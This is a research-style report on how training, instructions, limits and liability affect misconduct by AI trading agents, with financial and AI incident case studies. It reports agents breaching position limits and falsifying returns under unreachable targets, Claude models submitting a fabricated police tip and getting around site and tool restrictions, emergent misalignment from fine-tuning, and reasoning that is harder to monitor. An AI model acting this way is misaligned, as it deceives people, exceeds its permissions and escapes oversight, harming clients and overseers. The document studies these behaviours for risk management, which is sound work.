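Harmful training data can also affect larger models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including personal finance, made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong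 answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, and an operator is more likely to overlook subtle errors in its data.

However, when Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, they found a consistent effect in only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with the result for the much smaller Qwen model. The training data may explain much of the difference, since bad advice also had a stronger effect than insecure code on GPT-4o.

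Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had largely learned its task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Mixing in ordinary data may help too. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used ordinary conversations for half of the training data, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned. That model, trained on risky financial advice, had a misalignment rate of 18%.

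Repairing a model afterwards is less certain. In the GPT-4o study, about 200 good examples suppressed the effect after training on insecure code. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly quick recovery was largely due to differences in answer length in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of five of the finance model's 576 attention heads, which carry information between parts of a text, with the original model's. Misaligned answers to nine questions fell from 50.7% to 12.5%. An operator would need access to the model's internals to do this.

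An operator could unintentionally train an agent on bad advice. If it selected past recommendations by how much they earned, it could collect many reckless ones, particularly if the firm receives a share of gains and its records include no disastrous losses. These experiments did not test such data, so it is uncertain how far the misconduct would spread. Including ordinary data, stopping training early and testing the agent on subjects other than finance are still worthwhile precautions because they cost little.

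### Harm without a harmful instruction

Operators have more control over instructions than over training. Ethical instructions reduced deception in the insider-trading experiment but did not stop teams under a strong threat from trading illegally. Most operators will not threaten their agents, so experiments on ordinary business tasks are a better guide to everyday use.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models on 828 cases in five simulated settings: portfolio management; market making (quoting prices at which to buy and sell); financial advice and credit; hiring; and pricing on an online platform. The agents used software tools to take actions such as placing trades or setting wages. The researchers counted four kinds of harm: breaking a numerical rule, deceiving someone, discriminating, and using private information without authority.

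They also varied the source of the pressure. In some cases the user asked for the violation, and in others a manager, client or other party pushed for it. In the rest, the agent had a performance target and nobody asked it to break a rule. In these cases, between 10.1% and 29.5% of the agents' actions were violations, depending on the model. Across all the cases, the range was 8.5% to 40.6%. These rates exclude cases in which the agent took no action.

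Some prompts without a harmful request still put pressure on the agent. In one hiring case, the agent received a draft pay plan with a starting wage below the legal minimum and a warning that higher pay might freeze two of the 20 vacancies. The figures therefore describe agents under fairly heavy business pressure. Such pressure is common at real firms, but an operator could remove some of it from its prompts.

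The results most relevant to trading are those for portfolio managers with a limit on how large a single holding could be. The last column below comes from a longer experiment, in which the agents remembered earlier periods and their return target rose every ten periods.

| Model | Breaches in single decisions with only a return target | Breaches when the user asked for one | Breaches in the longer experiment after the target first rose |
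|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 90% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 100% |

All eight models refused open requests to exceed the limit, so they would all have passed a safety test made up only of such requests. The pattern was different for the minimum wage, where violation rates were between 0% and 25% without a request and between 44% and 100% with one. An operator therefore has to test models both with and without a request to break the rule.

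In the longer experiment, all eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what the permitted trades could achieve, and the average breach rate jumped to 87.5%. In matched runs where the target stayed fixed, no model ever breached the limit. The two sets of runs differed only in the target, which is good evidence that the higher target caused the breaches. The results also show that short tests can be misleading, because GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had almost perfect records on single decisions.

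Avoiding unreachable targets costs an operator almost nothing directly, but an operator that earns a share of gains may have a reason to set them. Operators also can't rely on a gradual rise in violations as a warning, because most models went from full compliance to near-constant violation in one step. A target that rose more slowly might produce a more gradual change. Newer models than the ones tested are now available, and they may resist the pressure better.

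### What limits cap and what they leave open

Ling and colleagues let the forbidden trades go through so that they could count them. A broker's software could have rejected those trades, as American and European rules already require for some kinds of dangerous orders. Unlike training and instructions, such a limit works whatever the agent tries to do, provided the agent cannot change it or trade by another route.

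A limit on position size caps the loss from any one investment. If an agent managing £50,000 can put no more than 20% into one company's shares, the collapse of that company costs the account at most £10,000. The agent can still lose more if it buys several companies' shares and they fall together.

A limit on the order rate gives people time to react. If an agent can send at most r orders a minute, each worth at most q, and someone stops it after t minutes, its total trading cannot exceed

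r × q × t

If an agent can place ten orders a minute of up to £5,000 each, and 20 minutes pass before anyone intervenes, it can place at most £1 million of orders. Halving either the response time or the order size halves that maximum.

The account balance caps the customer's loss if the agent cannot borrow or make trades that can lose more than the money put in. It does not cap other people's losses, such as those from spoofing or from thousands of small accounts selling the same share at once.

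Limits can also hinder legitimate trading. On ordinary market-making tasks in *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), order checks stopped agents from trading with themselves but also reduced one model's two-sided trades by about 15%.

Limits like these also permit a long series of small, harmful trades, such as the 200 round trips that cost a customer a third of their account in the earlier example. A cap on total trading costs or monthly losses would stop that pattern, but a firm has to anticipate each pattern to write a limit against it.

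Limits on orders cannot prevent deceptive reports. In one of Ling and colleagues' advice cases, a client mentions a competitor's higher return, and the agent can either match that figure or give the product's true record. In cases of this type, between 31% and 71% of the agents' actions involved falsifying information, although nobody had asked them to. The rates were 52% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for GLM-5, the two models that most reliably respected the position limit in single decisions. A firm could prevent many of these falsehoods by having ordinary software insert returns and fees from its records, so that the agent writes only the surrounding text.

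A firm can also read an agent's written reasoning, which revealed most violations in the experiment on buying printer toner. This check may become weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A firm can compare an agent's reports with its trades without relying on its reasoning.

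### Comparing the levers

| Lever | Who holds it | Harm it can reduce | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| General training | Developer | Misconduct in many situations, including deceptive reports | Failures unlike those in training and testing; exploitation of flawed rewards |
| Fine-tuning | Developer; operator if it has access | Known failures that a benchmark can measure | Unmeasured failures, including new ones that the fine-tuning creates |
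| Instructions and targets | Operator and user | Misconduct that bad orders or unreachable targets provoke | Misconduct under strong pressure; honest mistakes |
| Limits | Broker and operator; user within their settings | Large or rapid losses, whatever their cause | Deception, small harmful trades, many agents acting together |

The residual risk therefore differs between firms. An operator using a closed model may be unable to train away the model's tendency to falsify figures, although the developer could reduce it. If only the operator were liable, it would mostly respond by improving limits, instructions and targets, unless it could switch to a better model or persuade the developer to retrain the current one.

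Training and instructions mainly make a bad decision less likely, while limits mainly reduce the loss it causes. In the £200 million example, a yearly risk of 2% gives an expected harm of £4 million a year. The two effects multiply, so if training halves the risk and limits cut the possible loss to £20 million, expected harm falls to £200,000 a year. The effect of the limits is easier to predict because it depends on arithmetic and working software rather than on how well training generalises.

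### How to measure transmission before deployment

A firm can measure how a precaution changes an agent's conduct by running the agent with and without it in the same simulated market. The test should include cases that the agent's trainers have never seen, or the firm may repeat Anthropic's experience with test-like scenarios. It should also last long enough for targets to rise and for the agent to build a history.

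The test also has to put the agent under pressure. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for misconduct by AI agents, recorded misconduct rates near zero when the scenarios contained neither a threat to the agent nor an opportunity to misbehave. No two models were vulnerable to the same combination of situations, so each model has to be tested separately.

Testers should count the orders that limits reject as well as those that go through, because an agent that attempts 50 forbidden trades and completes none is safe only while the limits work. They should also compare every report with the trading record, since checking trades alone would miss the falsified returns.

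To turn the results into expected harm, the firm can add up the following product over all the situations i that it has tested:

h = Σ (frequency of i) × (failure rate in i) × (loss per failure in i)

The test measures how often an agent fails in a given situation, and limits help to bound the loss, but how often that situation arises is often a guess. If an agent fails 90% of the time when its target is out of reach and never otherwise, its overall failure rate is 4.5% if targets are out of reach 5% of the time and 9% if they are out of reach 10% of the time.

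Testing under pressure also needs fewer runs. A firm needs about 330 runs of each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 12%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in yearly risk from 2% to 1.22%, which the firm achieved in the earlier example by spending £1.06 million on care, would take about 4,100 simulated years of each version, and the result would still depend on how accurate the simulation was.

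Before fine-tuning a model, a firm could forecast the effects. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) asks forecasters to estimate the probability that training on a particular dataset will make a particular failure more common. The forecasters see the data, the training settings and the model's original failure rate. A worrying forecast could lead a firm to reject a dataset before paying for the training, but the firm would still need to test any model it did train.

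None of these tests measures how a firm's stake affects its effort. A regulator could measure this by phasing in a higher capital charge for trading agents and choosing at random which of a group of similar firms face it first. Before the firms deployed their new agents, the regulator would record what each had spent on training, testing and limits, and put all the agents through the same undisclosed tests. The difference in expected harm between the two groups would estimate transmission as a whole. If there were no difference, unchanged spending would suggest that the charge was too small to influence the firms, while higher spending would suggest that they had spent the money on the wrong measures or lacked access to the right ones.

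## Cases in which firms lost control of trading programs or AI agents

Without a trial of that kind, the main evidence from firms with real money at stake comes from accidents. The three trading cases below involve ordinary software and human misconduct or mistakes, so the firms had more control over their programs than an operator has over a language model that someone else trained. Two more recent cases involve AI agents, one of which held money.

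### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares and could lose a lot of money from a mistake in its own orders. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange launched a new programme for retail orders. Knight had written code for the programme, but a technician had copied it to only seven of the eight servers that ran the firm's order router. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier. The new orders activated this function, which no longer tracked whether an order had been filled and so kept sending more.

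Knight Capital's router sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight traded 397 million shares, and the SEC put its eventual loss at more than $460 million.

Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old function on those servers too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it, and the positions grew to more than $6 billion. An enforced limit would probably have kept the loss to a few million dollars at most.

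Knight's shareholders paid for nearly all of this. The share price fell by about 75% in two days, and a group of investors rescued the firm with $400 million in return for a majority stake. Knight merged with a rival, Getco, within a year. In October 2013 the SEC imposed a $12 million penalty and required an independent consultant to review the firm's controls. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings, according to Investment Executive.

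The penalty was 2.6% of the trading loss. In the £200 million example, a firm would spend about £37,000 more a year on care if damages rose by 2.6%. The consultant's review probably mattered more, because it dealt directly with the firm's controls.

The Knight case suggests that giving a firm a larger financial stake may not be enough to make its trading programs safe. Knight bore most of the loss itself, whereas the usual worry is that a firm will leave the loss to outsiders. Many of those who traded with Knight made money, although its orders distorted prices in dozens of stocks, which caused some external loss. Knight's owners could hardly have had a stronger financial reason to avoid the accident, but the technician who missed a server and the staff who received the emails had far less to lose. Shavell identified this problem with employees.

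### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed the value into the field for the number of units, according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares across 349 stocks, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

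The FCA found that Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket, but the other $189 billion went to an algorithm that would sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received, and Sweden's main share index had briefly fallen by as much as 8%. The algorithm's slow schedule therefore limited the damage more than the controls designed to catch mistakes did.

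A pop-up listed 711 warnings, most of them out of view, and the Citigroup trader could override them all at once. The FCA found no "hard block" that would have rejected the whole basket, according to its notice, quoted in LBC's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in ‘fat-finger’ error*. Retail brokers that ask customers to approve an AI agent's trades could have the same problem, since a person who sees many warnings a day learns to click through them.

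Two British regulators fined Citigroup in May 2024. The FCA fined it £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined it another £33.9 million (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2024). Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* notes that each fine included a 30% discount for settling, without which the total would have been about £88 million instead of £61.6 million. The mistake had also cost Citigroup roughly $50 million in trading losses. Unlike at Knight, the fines exceeded the trading loss, but the fines and the loss together came to less than 1% of the group's 2022 profit. Investors who had sold at the artificially low prices received nothing from the fines.

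Citigroup already had strong reasons to improve its controls, as an American regulator had fined the group's main bank $400 million in October 2020 over its risk management and internal controls. The PRA found that the London firm's trading controls had failings from April 2018 to May 2022, so the failings continued for 19 months after the American fine. This is only a weak test of deterrence, because the American fine was against a different company in the group and concerned a wider set of problems.

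Citigroup said it had strengthened its systems immediately after the mistake. If so, most of the repair came about two years before the British fines. The prospect of a fine may have encouraged the repair, but the embarrassment and the trading loss would have done so too.

### Two Sigma's unprotected models

By March 2019, employees at Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund firm that trades on forecasts from computer models, had recognised weaknesses in how the firm protected its models. For example, many staff could edit a database that held the models' settings. Two Sigma did not fix the weaknesses until August 2023.

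Starting in November 2021, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The changes cost some funds and accounts about $165 million, while others gained more than $400 million. Prosecutors allege that the employee wanted higher pay, and that he made further changes to hide the earlier ones once the firm had discovered them. The firm dismissed him in 2024, and Foley, a law firm, reports that he was later charged with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering.

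In January 2025 the SEC ordered Two Sigma to pay $90 million in penalties for failing to address the weaknesses and supervise the employee. The firm had repaid the $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the investigation, and it settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also objected to agreements requiring departing employees to declare that they had not complained to any government agency, which could have made outside detection less likely.

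If Two Sigma had restricted access to its models during the 32 months between March 2019 and November 2021, the employee could not have changed them so easily. The precaution was technically simple, and staff had already identified the need for it. Effort could therefore have improved the models' conduct, but the firm's financial stake did not lead it to make that effort.

A possible explanation is that Two Sigma had too little at stake in this failure. Its clients bore the $165 million loss until it decided to repay them. Clients as a whole gained overall, so a manager watching only the firm's total returns would have seen little cause for alarm. A firm that charges a share of gains could also have earned more from the funds that did well. That is a reason to check who changed an AI trading agent and when, regardless of its results.

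### Anthropic's tests on live websites

Anthropic had fewer legal obligations at stake than these trading firms but more control over its software. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
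- getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, notified each agency and briefed the White House.

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had asked to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip about a sighting it had made up. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). That gap explains why the model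 could use the form but not why it lied on it, a failure that training would have to correct.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The harm stayed small because of the spam filter, which was not one of Anthropic's precautions.

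Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training. By suspending access, Anthropic is probably giving up some realism in its tests. But Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, notes that the behaviour had also occurred in internal use, which the suspension does not cover.

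Anthropic had already disclosed more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed some records, and the company didn't find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August, when it was gathering material to share with METR, an independent evaluator.

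Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Anthropic reported these results on 9 September but did not find the false police tip until 28 September, so the tip was either outside that search or less serious than the cases the company was looking for. An operator with thousands of trading agents would also depend on automated searches, which miss problems their designers did not think to look for.

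After the summer's incidents, Anthropic also built a program that watches models during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, if a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Like a broker's check on orders, it acts before the harm occurs. It might not have stopped the false tip, though, because that model was supposed to have internet access.

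Anthropic was both developer and operator in these tests, so it could retrain the model, rewrite the instructions and cut the connection. Different firms usually hold these powers when a customer connects Claude to a brokerage account. Even with all of them, Anthropic took ten weeks to notice the tip. A broker that sees only orders, or a developer that sees only conversations, would have less information.

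Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. A trading agent that cannot place one large order might likewise split it into several smaller ones, so firms that limit the size of each order should also limit the total.

### The crypto agent that gave away its tokens

An OpenAI employee built the crypto agent Lobstar Wilde in February 2026 with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). On 22 February, within three days of going live, the agent tried to send a small gift to a stranger on X but sent all its tokens instead. In a post on X, it valued them at about $250,000.

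The stranger had asked for the equivalent of about $300 for a medical expense. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that the agent sent about 52,439,000 tokens instead of the intended 52,439. DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens* reports that the builder blamed a technical fault, which he said had reset the agent's session and erased its memory of its own state. Both accounts could be true, since an agent that has lost the record of what it owns is more likely to miss a number a thousand times too large.

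The size of the loss is uncertain. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, puts it at $441,000, perhaps because it used a different token price. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000 because few people wanted to buy them. The tokens' nominal value therefore overstates the builder's cash loss.

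The transfer was visible at once, but that did not help because nobody can reverse a blockchain transfer without the recipient's cooperation. A limit of $500 per transfer would have allowed the gift and stopped the mistake. As far as public accounts show, the builder had his own money at stake and still relied on an instruction, perhaps because he saw the agent as an experiment. He did not withdraw it after the accident, and it kept posting on X.

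Customers of ordinary brokers have some protections that the builder lacked, but they are not insured against this kind of mistake. Finder explains that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, which protects American brokerage accounts, covers up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets if the broker fails. It does not cover losses from a trade that an agent should not have made. Finder also compared the disclosures of five companies that offer AI trading to retail customers, including SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

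### No known penalty over an AI trading agent

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have penalised a firm over a trading agent that runs on a language model. This is little evidence of how often such agents fail, because regulators penalised Knight 14 months after its accident and Citigroup two years after its own, and Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents only in May 2026.

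Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman to explain the agency's position on brokerage AI agents, including the accountability of AI developers. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction, and asks what could replace proof of intent if an agent committed a similar offence in the securities markets.

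The SEC's deterrence currently depends heavily on finding a responsible person. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in the year to September and obtained orders for $343 million in civil penalties. Two-thirds of its 235 standalone actions charged at least one individual, which the SEC describes as a way to maximise deterrence. If an AI agent's misconduct cannot be traced to anyone's decision, the SEC can pursue only the firm, and only for an offence that does not require intent.

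### Whether the stakes failed or worked

| Case | Cost to the firm or builder, apart from penalties | Penalty | Time before the problem was stopped or found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | More than $460m | $12m | 45 minutes of trading, after 97 unheeded emails |
| Citigroup | Roughly $50m | £61.6m | About 15 minutes |
| Two Sigma | $165m repaid | $90m | More than four years after staff noticed the weaknesses |
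| Anthropic's false tip | No known payment | None known | 72 days |
| Lobstar Wilde | About $250,000 on paper | None known | Visible at once, but irreversible |

On a pessimistic reading, the risk of large losses did not prevent these failures. Knight risked ruin and still left an old function on a live server. Its near-collapse was a warning to other brokers, yet Merrill Lynch's orders disrupted trading on at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014. Merrill had limits on order size, but it set one at 5 million shares for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The SEC fined Merrill $12.5 million in 2016.

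This reading is persuasive for Knight and fairly persuasive for Citigroup, but it is much weaker for Two Sigma and Anthropic, because most of the immediate harm fell on others. Economists would expect a firm with too small a stake to neglect dangers to its clients, so these failures could equally support increasing firms' stakes.

Afterwards, Two Sigma closed the gaps and repaid its clients, Citigroup strengthened its controls, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents and stopped using the live internet in its evaluations. A more optimistic reading is that having something at stake might make firms learn faster from a first accident, even if it doesn't prevent one.

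But it is unclear how much of this the stakes caused. Almost any firm would repair a fault that had just cost it $460 million or put it in the newspapers. Knight and Citigroup also had little choice about disclosure, since their trades were visible to the whole market. Anthropic's disclosure is more impressive because the police had not noticed the false tip, but no court or regulator is known to have forced the company to publish. It may have published out of concern for its reputation or because of its staff's views about safety. The prospect of large damages could even have discouraged it from publishing, as Ramakrishnan's argument about internal safety reports implies.

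More cases of this kind cannot settle either reading, because accidents that firms prevent rarely become public. If Citigroup's controls had blocked all $444 billion, whatever persuaded the bank to install them would have succeeded completely, but few people outside the bank would have heard about the typing error.

Studying only the firms that had accidents can hide the effect of having a lot at stake. Suppose that 1,000 firms have a lot at stake and a 1.22% yearly risk of an accident, while another 1,000 have nothing at stake and a 2% risk. In an average year, about 12 firms in the first group and 20 in the second have an accident, so the stakes prevent about eight. But someone who studies only the 12 will see that they all had a strong reason to be careful, and may conclude that such reasons make no difference.

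Differences in disclosure also distort the record. A developer that searches 481 million records and publishes what it finds will appear to have more incidents than one that never looks. Higher stakes could raise the number of known incidents even as agents become safer, if firms search harder, or lower it while the danger stays the same, if firms hide what they find.

### Statistical evidence on deterring firms

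Statistical studies can avoid part of this problem by including firms that had no accident. The most relevant ones come from outside AI.

In *For Richer, for Poorer* (2021), Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran studied bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880. Bank managers could then be personally liable for their banks' losses. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws took effect, so bankers who married later had less family wealth at risk. Their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was strongest when the wife came from a wealthy family, as one would expect if liability was the cause.

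The study is good evidence that a personal stake can affect how much risk a firm takes. But the managers made the lending decisions themselves, so the study doesn't test whether a firm's effort can control an AI model.

Fines can deter firms other than the one that pays. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) examines water pollution from American pulp and paper mills and finds that an additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from the regulator's stronger reputation for enforcement, and sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. A study of only the fined mills would have missed most of the benefit, and a case study of only Knight would similarly miss any effect its fine had on other firms.

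Mills measure their discharges regularly, so managers and regulators can see whether a precaution works. In this respect, mills are easier to deter than trading firms, which may go many years without an accident whether or not they are careful.

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British firms' share prices after regulators announced penalties. Reputational losses averaged almost nine times the fine, but they occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors who dealt with the firm, not third parties. An operator whose agent cheats its own clients may therefore lose far more than the fine. The case for large fines is stronger when an agent disrupts the wider market, because the operator may lose little beyond the fine itself.

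*Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity* (Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2021) used the introduction of the market access rule to study how order checks affect liquidity, or how easily investors can trade. Liquidity does not show whether mistaken orders became rarer, and a study of serious accidents would need a great deal of data. If it needed as much as the simulated test described earlier, about 4,100 firm-years per group, researchers would have to follow 100 similar firms in each group for 41 years.

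Researchers would get answers sooner by studying rejected orders, because a broker's systems may refuse many of an agent's orders for every serious accident. After a regulator fined one broker, researchers could compare how often agents at other brokers attempted forbidden orders before and after the fine. They would have to check that those brokers had not loosened their limits, since a broker with Merrill's limit of 5 million shares would reject very few orders.
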